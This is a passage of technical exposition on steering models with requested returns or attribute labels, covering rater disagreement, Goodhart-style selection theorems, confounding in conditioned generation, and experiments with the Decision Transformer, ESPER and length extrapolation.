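Few real responses can divide raters as much as these. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues also clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and dropped about 10 per cent of the samples because raters disagreed too much about helpfulness. Agreement on helpfulness rose to 0.791, but agreement on verbosity reached only 0.548.

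Some responses do divide raters, however. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, including those that the published version leaves out, and in a similar dataset, MultiPref. Raters disagreed about which of two responses was better in 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs. In 15 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

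Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes. Verbosity contributed to 44 per cent of the sampled HelpSteer2 disagreements, formatting to 32 per cent, and errors in the responses to 24 per cent. One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Such raters disagree because they want different things, not because they are careless. More ratings would give a better estimate of the average taste, but a particular user may not share it.

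An attribute predictor like SteerLM's gives the same text the same score every time, so its labels don't vary by chance, but it can also hide disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on combined HelpSteer2 scores and compared its scores for the two responses in each pair. The scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better response, and by 1.34 points even when raters were strongly split. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained predictors that output a range of likely ratings instead of a single number. These predictors were better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use the predicted spread as an extra label and let users request a response that few people would dislike.

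### Replies the model does not control

In a conversation, the user's replies are another source of chance. Suppose a company trains a model on support conversations labelled with the customer's final rating. A customer writes, "It stopped working." Some assistants ask which product the customer means, and these conversations usually end with a 3. Others assume it's the printer, and the customer gives them a 4 if they are right and a 0 if they aren't.

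A model asked for a 4 imitates the conversations in which the guess was right, so it learns to guess, much as Paster and colleagues' agent learned to gamble. The HelpSteer datasets avoid this problem because their raters score each response on its own, so the score doesn't depend on what the user writes next.

### Very high scores

A score can also mislead without any divisive responses, if its errors are sometimes very large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when someone selects only items with very high scores. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The score is U = V + X, where V is the item's true value and X is the error. Their theorem assumes that V and X are independent and that

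- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞, where X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X;
- t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞, for some p > 1.

Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

As the threshold rises, the selected items become no better on average than items picked at random. The second condition is that X has a heavy tail, so a huge total error nearly always comes from one huge draw rather than two fairly large ones. The third is that huge true values are much rarer than huge errors.

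The tail of the error distribution determines how much a good item's true value helps it pass the threshold. To reach a score of 100, an item with a true value of 3 needs an error of at least 97, while an item with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 100. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², the better item is (100/97)² = 1.06 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 1,000, it is only 0.6 per cent more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of a higher true value.

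Errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, behave very differently. With a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of only 10, the good item is about 170 billion times as likely to pass, because it needs an error of 7 rather than 10. The advantage keeps growing with the threshold. A companion theorem covers this case. If X and V are independent, P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, then E[V | X + V > t] → ∞.

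Both theorems assume independence, and Kwa and colleagues think that real scores violate it. In their example, true values are normal with variance 1. Mediocre items, with true values between −1 and 1, have normal errors with variance 4, and other items have no error. The probability of a true value of at least 10 is about 10⁻²³, while a mediocre item can score 10 with an error of about 9, which has a probability of a few in a million. Nearly every item that scores at least 10 is therefore mediocre, although the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because the mediocre items with the highest true values need the smallest errors, but it still does not grow without limit.

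*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the assumption of independence, and reaches a more reassuring result for one kind of light-tailed error. If the true value and the error are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, selecting for a higher score keeps raising the true value, even when the two are correlated. This is consistent with the example with mediocre items, because joint normality makes the errors equally spread out at every true value, which rules out the pattern that caused the trouble there.

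Selection can also do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst items. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected items falls to its minimum. With one setting of the error's tail, raising the threshold tenfold makes the average a hundred times smaller.

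Ratings from 0 to 4 have no tails in this sense, because no score can exceed 4. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. The theorem is more relevant to game scores and to predictors with unbounded outputs. Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two such predictors, both open models that score responses. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. For text, the more likely danger is therefore that errors depend on quality, as they do for divisive responses. Such errors can cause harm even on a scale with five values.

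A score can also fail when a program searches for inputs that maximise it. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, tested a text model that writes from a control code, a list of numbers representing attributes such as sentiment and tense. Small classifiers inside the model predict the attributes from the code. To request particular values, a program adjusted the code until the classifiers predicted them. On restaurant reviews, four models produced the requested values only 41 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for random guessing.

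The optimised codes failed because they were unlike any the generator had learned from, not because of confounding. They lay three to seven times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. When Bing and Shao instead predicted the average training code for each set of labels, the same four models improved to 55 to 76 per cent, even on a combination of attributes missing from training.

### Conditioning and intervening

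Hidden causes can mislead a model even if every label is accurate. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the problem with a game in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

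A model trained on these records learns that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. This is true of the expert's choices, but when the model plays, it has no basis for choosing between the boxes and picks one at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty and finds the frog half the time.

Writing a for the choice of box and θ for the location of the prize, the model has calculated

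P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1.

The correct calculation is

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2.

The notation do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. Statisticians call this intervening, as opposed to conditioning on an observed action. The two formulas differ only in the last term. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is, so P(θ | a) is 1 for the chosen box, but the probability stays at 1/2 when the model chooses because its own choice provides no such evidence. The location of the prize is a confounder because it influences both the expert's action and the outcome.

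Ortega and colleagues argue that requesting a goal or a return involves the same mistake. The user chooses the request freely, but the model treats it as an observation, and so as evidence that circumstances are like those in which the goal was reached. In Paster and colleagues' game, the model can likewise be seen as treating the request for 1 point as evidence that Gamble B was going to win.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose support staff can see each customer's account while they write, but the training data leaves the accounts out. Checkers look up the accounts and score the replies for correctness. A reply such as "Your refund will arrive on 4 May" nearly always scores 4, because the staff looked up the date. A vaguer reply scores lower. A model asked for correctness 4 will therefore state a definite date, even though it can't see the account. The guarantee doesn't apply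 here because it covers labels that depend only on the prompt and the response, and this label also depends on the account.

### Delusions in trained models

Ortega and colleagues call this error an auto-suggestive delusion, because the model treats its own output as evidence about the world. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a language model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because people who named an author in the training data usually knew who it was.

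Douglas and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated 15-switch padlock. Part of the secret code was the same in every game, and the last five settings changed at random. The experts in the training games always knew the whole code. A small transformer trained on these games could learn the constant part but had to guess the rest. It still tended to predict that the padlock would open after its own moves, because the padlock had always opened for the experts.

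The remedy was to let the model play, relabel its failed attempts as failures and train it further on those games. The gap between its predictions and the true outcomes, measured as a KL divergence (0 means two sets of probabilities are identical), fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The new training data corrected the model's predictions about its own moves but couldn't supply the missing part of the code.

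The same work identifies a related problem, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden cause is the player's identity. In its example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses. The training games come from players who choose at random.

A random player who starts with a diamond has to choose two more diamonds to win, so that start wins a quarter of the time. Starting with a heart wins half the time, so two-thirds of the winning games start with a heart. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond, because every winning game with that start continues with diamonds. Its first move reflects the mistakes random players make after choosing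 a diamond, which the model would not make. Its overall chance of winning is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, compared with 3/8 for a random player and 1 for the best strategy.

This loss occurs only because chance affects the result after a heart. If the cards alone determined the result, a perfectly conditioned model would win from either start. For text, the problem therefore arises mainly when labels are unreliable. A model might avoid starting a difficult proof because most authors who tried one made a mistake, and instead choose a vague argument that raters accept half the time.

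Repeated training on the model's own successes also helps here. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this repeated training converges to an optimal policy if the task has finitely many states and steps, the model sees the full state, success is a yes-or-no outcome at the end, and the initial policy gives every action some probability.

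Douglas and colleagues tested this on noughts and crosses, with a model trained on all 255,168 possible games and an opponent that moved at random. When the model moved first without a request, it averaged 0.57, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Requesting a win raised the average to 0.71, and two rounds of further training on the model's own games raised it to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily over the two rounds, although the theory predicts a fall only in the long run. They leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

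### Confounded attribute labels

The prompt's difficulty, the author's skill, the response's length and the rater's taste can all influence a score, and they affect requests in different ways.

An ideally trained model would take the prompt's difficulty into account, since it sees the prompt. A real network may instead learn to infer the attribute from the prompt and pay too little attention to the label. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem with news headlines. The researchers trained a model on 88,596 articles, each labelled by whether its headline was short or long. Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, as did articles that mentioned certain large news outlets. Another model could predict the label from the article alone with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for always guessing "long".

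Chai and colleagues then requested both lengths for each test article. The model delivered the requested length 89.6 per cent of the time when it matched the article's real headline, but only 64.1 per cent of the time when it didn't. A headline's length depends only on the headline, so an ideal model with any coverage would never miss. The real model missed because it had few training examples of short headlines for the kind of article that usually has a long one. Difficult prompts could weaken requests for helpfulness in the same way. In HelpSteer2, however, the prompt is only a weak clue to helpfulness, which has a correlation of −0.08 with prompt length and −0.05 with the number of turns.

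The author or the subject can cause side effects as well as steering errors. If skilled authors also write formally, a request for high helpfulness will bring in formality. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, describe the general problem with two formulas, in which x is the text, a is the attribute and z is the confounder:

p(x | a) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) × p(z | a)

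p(x | do(a)) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) × p(z).

Ordinary attribute-conditioned fine-tuning learns the first distribution, so requesting a also changes how often each value of z occurs. The second distribution keeps each value of z at its normal frequency.

To test the difference, Hu and Li selected Yelp reviews so that 90 per cent of those about restaurants were positive and 90 per cent of those about other businesses were negative. An ordinary conditioned model trained on these reviews produced the requested sentiment 79 per cent of the time. It also produced the type of business usually paired with that sentiment in the training data 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no connection. A user who asked for a positive review therefore usually got a restaurant review.

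The causal model estimates the confounder and tries to keep it unchanged when the attribute changes. It produced the requested sentiment 96 per cent of the time, and the match between sentiment and type of business fell to 60 per cent. Only 10,000 of the 510,000 training reviews had a label for the type of business. Filling in the missing labels with a classifier and then conditioning on them in the ordinary way hardly helped. The causal method also worked on short biographies in which gender was strongly correlated with occupation, but the text became less fluent by an automatic measure.

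Unlike a hidden cause, length is part of the text, so a bias towards long answers doesn't stop an ideal model from earning the requested label. The correlation between response length and helpfulness was 0.20 in HelpSteer and 0.08 in HelpSteer2, so this bias may be weaker in the newer dataset. When two features always occur together, no amount of data can show which one the raters liked. This difficulty also affects assistants asked for traits that usually go together.

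Raters' tastes become a confounder when raters choose what they rate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe medical experts and lay users who write their own prompts and then judge the responses. The experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A model trained on these judgements may learn to treat jargon as part of what makes medical answers helpful, and use it when a lay user requests high helpfulness. Reading the responses alone would not reveal this mistake, because it comes from who rated them.

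Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which the observed connection between texts and judgements equals the causal one. Each recorded judgement must be the one the rater would give to that text. The texts raters see must be unrelated to their tastes. Every combination of prompt and responses, or at least of the features that affect the judgement, must have some chance of appearing.

### When confounding does no harm

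Confounding is harmless if the model's input includes the confounder. Ortega and colleagues show that, in the game with the boxes, conditioning and intervening give the same answer once the input includes the prize's location. A detailed prompt can have the same effect if it indirectly reveals the missing fact. The support model would stop inventing refund dates if its prompts included the customer's account details, both in training and in use.

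Assigning attributes at random also removes the problem, because p(z | a) then equals p(z) and Hu and Li's two formulas agree. A confounder also doesn't stop an ideal model from delivering the requested value when the label depends only on the prompt and the response. An ideal version of the Yelp model would write a positive review whenever asked for one, though usually about a restaurant. Naming another kind of business in the prompt would prevent this, as long as the training data included some positive reviews of such businesses.

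### What better data can correct

Repeated ratings reduce the random error in a label, but they can't remove a bias that all raters share. If everyone overrates long answers, a hundred ratings will measure that preference more precisely. Repeated ratings also can't make up for a fact missing from the prompt. If the correct date is in the customer's account but not in the prompt, a hundred checkers with access to the account would all approve it.

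If a developer assigns prompts to raters at random, experts no longer judge mainly the technical answers. But experts and lay users may still want different things, and a single average may suit neither group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend estimating judgements separately for different kinds of rater when the raters' characteristics are known.

A developer with an existing dataset can imitate random assignment by repeating examples whose attribute is unusual for their prompt. Chai and colleagues sampled each example in proportion to 1/p(attribute | prompt), so that a short headline with a 10 per cent probability for its article counted ten times. On a test set with equal numbers of short and long headlines, accuracy rose only from 78 to 79 per cent. When the task was to write sentences of a requested type for summaries of peer reviews, accuracy fell from 76.5 to 71.2 per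 cent, although repeated runs varied widely. Resampling also can't supply a combination of prompt and attribute that never occurred in the data.

A model's own outputs can supply training texts for the labels an example does not have. In Chai and colleagues' FAST method, a first model writes a new text for each of those labels. A classifier or a simple rule discards the texts that lack the requested attribute, and a new model trains on the rest together with the original data. Accuracy rose from 78 to 82.5 per cent for headlines, from 76.5 to 87.1 per cent for review sentences and from 68.1 to 80.5 per cent for search advertisements.

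This method depends on an accurate check of the outputs. The padlock model improved its predictions because the game recorded whether the lock had opened, and a support model would need someone to look up the real refund dates. A classifier trained on confounded data can repeat the original error. Hu and Li trained their classifier on the skewed Yelp reviews, and it identified sentiment correctly in only 83 per cent of a balanced set. When Chai and colleagues used a weaker classifier to filter the search advertisements, the gain in accuracy shrank from 12.4 to 8.5 percentage points.

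## Experiments in games and simulated robotics

The proofs assume an agent that applies Bayes' rule exactly, but a real network trained on limited data can only approximate it. Games and simulated robots make real networks easy to test, because the program that runs the task also calculates the return, so no rater is needed. A researcher can request a series of returns and compare each one with the return the agent achieves.

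### Requests that work

Chen and colleagues ran this test with the Decision Transformer on Atari games and simulated robots. The Atari data held 500,000 steps, 1 per cent of what a conventional agent recorded while learning to play. The robot data included everything agents did while learning to score about a third as much as an expert. The data therefore covered a wide range of returns.

Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost exactly in Pong and for two of the robots. On the other tasks, the correlation alone doesn't rule out large gaps between the two.

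In the submarine game Seaquest, some requests for scores above the best episode in the data also worked. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the model played Seaquest badly, scoring 2.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, so even these requests were probably for weak play.

Another test involved a rare return. An agent passes through three rooms and earns a reward at the door in the last one, but only if it picked up a key in the first. The training data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1 per cent of the time. After training on 1,000 random episodes, about 30 of them successful, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time when asked to. With 10,000 episodes it reached 94.6 per cent. Imitating only the successful episodes worked about as well (69.9 and 95.1 per cent), so the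 model gained little or nothing from the failures here.

### Benchmarks that hide luck

Atari games and the usual robot simulations involve almost no randomness. Paster and colleagues point out that an agent can solve such tasks by repeating actions that worked before, so results that match the request on these tasks are not evidence that a method works when luck affects the outcome. On nine standard robot datasets, ESPER, their method for correcting for luck, averaged about 64 points and the Decision Transformer about 63, so these datasets barely distinguish a method that corrects for luck from one that doesn't.

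Paster and colleagues therefore built three tasks that involve chance. One is the game described earlier with a safe action and two losing gambles. Another is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it fails to use the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. Half of the training games come from a nearly perfect player, and half from a player that drops pieces only in the rightmost column, which wins only if the opponent doesn't block. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

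The third task is a short version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The agent earns 1 point if it builds a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The table gives each method's best average return, and the maximum on every task is 1. The conventional method is Conservative Q-Learning, which by design keeps its estimates of each action's value low.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conventional method | ESPER |
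|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for return conditioning is uncertain. *You Can't Count on Luck* lists an average return of 0.8 in its table, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, or a win rate of 60 per cent. The text may describe a simpler network, for which an appendix lists 0.24.

A rough calculation supports the higher figure for an ideal agent. Suppose the careful player always wins and the rightmost-column player wins one game in five. Five-sixths of the winning games come from careful play, and an agent that requests a win imitates the two players in that proportion. It wins 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/5 = 87 per cent of its games, for an average return of 0.73. Both published figures are below ESPER's 0.99, so ESPER ranks higher whichever is right.

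Paster and colleagues trained agents on between 5 and 100 per cent of a dataset of 5 million steps. The return-conditioned agent performed about the same regardless of the amount of data, while the returns ESPER achieved moved closer to those requested as the data grew. Both results agree with their theorem.

### How ESPER removes luck from the labels

ESPER has to group episodes by what the agent did rather than by how lucky it was before it can average the returns of similar episodes. The method has three phases.

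1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. A second network tries to predict the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and a third tries to predict the next state from the history and the cluster. The sorting network learns to help the second and hinder the third.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the original states and actions, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

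The first phase does most of the work. The sorting network learns by reducing

−β₁ log P(action | state, cluster) + β₂ log P(next state | history, cluster),

where β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each goal. Suppose the network put all the lucky wins in Connect Four into one cluster. The cluster would then reveal that the opponent was about to miss a block, which would make the next state easier to predict and increase the second term. Putting every episode into a single cluster would avoid this, but it would reveal nothing about how the agent plays, so the first term would be high. The best solution is to separate the careful games from the rightmost-column games and to keep wins and losses together within each cluster.

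If a player who uses the rightmost column wins one game in five, all of that player's games get the label 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A request for 1 then leads only to careful play.

The new labels also change which values users can request. Before relabelling, many episodes of 2048 had a return of exactly 1, but no style of play in the data achieved that return every time. The new labels matched the success rates of the players who produced the data, and users could set the agent to win anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent of its games. Averaging several ratings of a text also changes the available requests when it removes the top score from a dataset.

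ESPER works only if a network can learn to predict the environment reasonably well, which is hard in traffic. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by counting returns over fewer steps. In its simulated driving experiments, returns over the next 1,000 steps were harder to predict than returns over the next 100, because the effects of other drivers' choices accumulate.

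UNREST trains two networks to predict the return, one of which also sees the latest state. If seeing that state changes the prediction a lot, UNREST marks the moment as uncertain. During uncertain stretches, it removes the return and imitates the expert driver. Elsewhere, the label covers only the rewards up to the next uncertain stretch. UNREST beat strong alternatives by 5.2 points on a driving score in familiar scenarios and by 6.5 points in new ones. The drawback is that a request has no influence in the most unpredictable situations.

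### Requests beyond the data

Users often request a return higher than any in the data because they want the agent to outperform its examples. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) reports that such requests can make performance much worse, and that poor training data and the design of the network both contribute. Its remedy gives high-return episodes more weight in training and penalises the agent for straying from the data when the requested return is out of range. The agent then responds to an excessive request with ordinary good behaviour instead of behaving unpredictably.

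Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, reduce the problem to a single choice. The agent picks a number a and receives a reward of 1 − a². The best choice is 0, but the training data contain only numbers above 0.5 or below −0.5, so no example earned more than 0.75. A Decision Transformer failed to find the better actions, and a method that chooses the request automatically did not help. Adding a critic, a separate network that predicts the reward for any action, did help. The agent started from the Decision Transformer's suggestion and adjusted it step by step to raise the critic's prediction. This worked because the reward changes smoothly with a, so the critic's estimates remained reliable in the gap between the examples.

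A request can also have almost no coverage even though the data contain the right behaviour. Brandfonbrener and colleagues demonstrated this with a point that moves around a flat surface and has a goal region in the middle. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. They tested three rewards for this walk:

- The dense reward is 1 in the goal region and falls gradually with distance from it.
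- The sparse reward is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- The "ring of fire" reward is 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.

Return-conditioned agents did well with the dense reward and struggled with the sparse one. With the ring of fire, they never learned to achieve a positive return. A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring than in the goal, so almost every walk that reaches the goal has a negative return. The behaviour policy was the same in all three cases, and only the labels differed. A text dataset could have the same problem if brief, correct answers nearly always came with a fault that lowered their helpfulness scores.

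Results on larger benchmarks were also uneven. In mazes where a simulated ant has to join parts of different routes, conventional methods did much better than return-conditioned ones. The Decision Transformer did best when trained on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen. Those demonstrations were good but imperfect and covered few situations, which made conventional methods unstable. The conventional methods recovered on a pen dataset with 5,000 expert episodes.

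### Requests that become impossible during an episode

A reasonable request can fall outside the range of the training data after a few bad moves. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (Ding, Che and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a game of Pong that ends when one side has 20 points. The agent has already lost 19 points, and the request is for a return of 20. The agent would have to win 20 points in a row, and the data contain no such comeback, so the network has no examples of what to do.

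The Decision Transformer's subtraction rule makes this worse. Each lost point is a reward of −1, and subtracting −1 raises the request by 1. A request that starts at 20 therefore reaches 39 after 19 lost points, which is impossible from any position. The request moves further from anything in the agent's training as the agent plays worse.

Ding and colleagues instead choose a new request at every step. Their model estimates how likely each return is from the current state, and the program sets the request to the highest return that the agent has at least a 10 per cent chance of matching or exceeding. For a simulated walking robot trained on data of mixed quality, this raised the score from 72.2 with the subtraction rule to 80.6. With data that included many expert episodes, the score rose only from 109.6 to 111.0. The rule keeps every request within the data, but users can no longer choose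 the return, so it suits those who want the best performance rather than a particular level.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether training on episodes with low returns helps a Decision Transformer achieve high requested returns. They trained it on a whole dataset, on the best half and on the best fifth. For a simulated hopping robot, the scores were 77.3, 78.5 and 77.1, and the scores for two other robots varied just as little. They conclude that the network treats different requested returns as unrelated tasks.

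Their own model separately learns how often the behaviour policy takes an action and which returns follow it, the two factors of Bayes' rule. Low-return episodes are informative about both. On the same hopper data, the model scored 90.3 when trained on the best fifth and 98.3 when trained on all of it.

Chen and colleagues found that low-return data helped more when data were scarce. In the Atari game Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, compared with 28.5 for a network that imitated only the best 10 per cent of the data, or 50,000 steps. The discarded examples seem to matter most when few good ones remain, perhaps because the network can still learn from them how the game works.

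### Data with too little variety

A request can also lose its effect if the training data are too uniform. Su, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, trained a Decision Transformer to control traffic lights in a simulated city so that an ambulance could pass quickly. In the main dataset, 70 per cent of the episodes came from an "expert", a simple rule that turns every light green for the ambulance. Another 15 per cent were random, and the remaining 15 per cent came from a version of the expert that sometimes acted at random.

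| Training data | Ambulance travel time |
|---|---|
| 70% expert, 15% random, 15% noisy expert | 88.6 s |
| The same, with no requested return | 112.3 s |
| 90% expert, 5% random, 5% noisy expert | 96.2 s |
| Expert only | 118.5 s |
| No expert, half random and half noisy expert | 126.3 s |

The ambulance was slower when the model was trained on expert data alone than when it was trained on mixed data and given no request. Su and colleagues explain that the expert's returns were too similar for the model to learn what distinguishes a high return from a low one. The same would happen with a toxicity label if a developer deleted every toxic response before training. The remaining texts would all have nearly the same label, so the model would learn little about how to use it.

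But this can't be the whole explanation. A model that ignored the request and copied the expert should do about as well as the expert, whose travel time was 98.7 seconds, but the expert-only model took about 20 seconds longer. It may have overfitted, as Su and colleagues also suggest, or the request may have been outside the narrow range of its training data. Running the expert-only model with several requests would show how much the request mattered, but Su and colleagues report only one travel time for that model.

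With the mixed data, the request had a strong effect. As Su and colleagues lowered it from 100 to −400, travel time rose steadily from 72.4 to 138.2 seconds. As a side effect, the average delay for other drivers fell from 16.8 to 5.4 seconds.

Episode returns in the data ranged from −1,500 to −200, and most of these requests were above that range. The steady response is therefore some evidence of useful extrapolation, although the model may have seen similar numbers late in episodes, when little of the return was still to come. Su and colleagues measured travel time and delay but not the achieved return, so the steering error is unknown.

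They also tested an agent that receives requests for both the return and the total length of the queues it causes. With the strictest queue limit, other drivers' average delay stayed between 5.2 and 5.8 seconds whatever the requested return. With the loosest limit, it varied from 8.4 to 14.2 seconds. The agent seems to control the combination successfully, but the limits are hard to interpret because they were 0, −50 and −100, and a total of queue lengths can't be negative. Su and colleagues call the test preliminary.

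### Checking an action before taking it

Some recent methods check whether an action is likely to deliver the requested return before the agent takes it. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Doctor, which generates several possible actions by varying the requested return slightly. A verifier trained on the same data estimates the return that would follow each action, and Doctor takes the action whose estimate is closest to the original request.

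Pei and colleagues prove that for a single decision

|requested return − expected return of the chosen action| ≤ ρ + 2ε.

Here ρ is the gap between the request and the best candidate action, and ε is the verifier's largest error on the candidates. If the best action is 3 points from the request and the verifier is never wrong by more than 2, the chosen action is at most 7 points from the request. Generating more actions can reduce ρ but not ε. The limit doesn't cover a whole episode, where errors can accumulate and chance can affect the result.

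To test Doctor on requests that the training data barely covered, Pei and colleagues removed the best episodes from the data for two simulated robots. The Decision Transformer often missed requests in the range with little data, while Doctor's results were closer to the requested values. When a request was higher than the estimate for every possible action, Doctor took the action with the highest estimate.

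In a separate comparison on three robots, removing the verifier raised the average steering error from 16.2 to 26.2, from 10.4 to 12.9 and from 12.0 to 28.6. The second increase is small compared with the variation between training runs.

Low requests can fail too. In a simple maze, requests for returns of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. The agent earns reward at every step, even far from the goal, so a return of 10 may have been impossible.

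### Conditioning on advantage

A developer can also replace the return with the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the behaviour policy's average in the same state. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has trained robots this way. The user then asks for an action that is better than usual instead of asking for 90 points.

In the earlier example of the rare good action, the behaviour policy averages 0.18 points, so the good action's advantage is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72 and the bad one's is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08. An agent asked for a positive advantage always chooses the good action and averages 0.9 points, whereas an agent asked for a return of 1 averages 0.5.

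This depends on knowing each action's average. If the developer instead subtracts 0.18 from each episode's return, a lucky bad action gets 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 and counts as better than average. The agent then learns from the same episodes as before, and its average return falls back to 0.5. Like ESPER, advantage conditioning removes luck only if a separate model estimates the averages well.

Requesting a positive advantage also avoids the problem in Pong. Unless all actions in a state are equally good, at least one is better than average, so the request stays within the range of the data even when the agent is losing 19 to 0. But a user can't set a specific level by asking for "better than average". That request suits an attribute such as correctness, where more is always better, but not verbosity, where a user who requests 2 wants a medium-length answer.

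### From returns to attribute labels

These experiments isolate causes that are hard to separate in text, where a poor result could come from the model, the label or the person who rates the output. Brandfonbrener and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the behaviour policy the same, and Pei and colleagues removed a chosen range of returns. In both cases the program measured the outcome exactly.

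The networks, however, had far less prior knowledge than a language model. The traffic-light agent has 1.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned only from 5,000 simulated episodes. A language model can draw on its earlier training, so it may handle an out-of-range request better than these agents do, but their failures don't show whether it will.

The Connect Four result is relevant mainly to text labels that depend partly on chance. The Pong problem applies more directly to text models, even though a text request stays constant. For example, a model asked for verbosity 0 that has already written three long paragraphs can no longer meet the request, and its training data contain few examples of what to write next.

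Most of the tests also vary only one number. In addition to the traffic-light study, Pei and colleagues measured a second outcome in a simulated medical task, where changing the requested return traded clinical benefit against the risk of adverse events. Neither study removed a combination of values from the training data and then requested it, so they provide little evidence about unseen combinations.

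## Experiments that ask text models for values outside the training range

An out-of-range request has zero coverage, so researchers can't use the proofs to predict what a text model will write and have to test it. The results depend on how the requested number enters the network, and on whether the model can meet the request by counting or needs words it has not learned to use.

### Requests for longer sentences

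Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) ran an early controlled test in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*. They trained small transformers and LSTMs to write sentences of a requested length. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The training sentences had at most 20 words, counting punctuation marks as words, and the test requests ranged from 21 to 30.

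They also compared four ways of feeding in the requested number. A learned embedding is a list of values that the network learns separately for each length. A sinusoidal encoding represents the length by the heights of several waves at that point. The other two methods use the raw number, either once or copied many times. The table shows how often each network produced exactly the requested length.

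| Input | LSTM, up to 20 | LSTM, 21–30 | Transformer, up to 20 | Transformer, 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding | 52.5% | 10.0% | 82.0% | 11.1% |
| Sinusoidal encoding | 43.0% | 8.9% | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Raw number | 95.5% | 93.3% | 81.0% | 62.2% |
| Raw number, copied | 95.5% | 100.0% | 49.5% | 7.8% |

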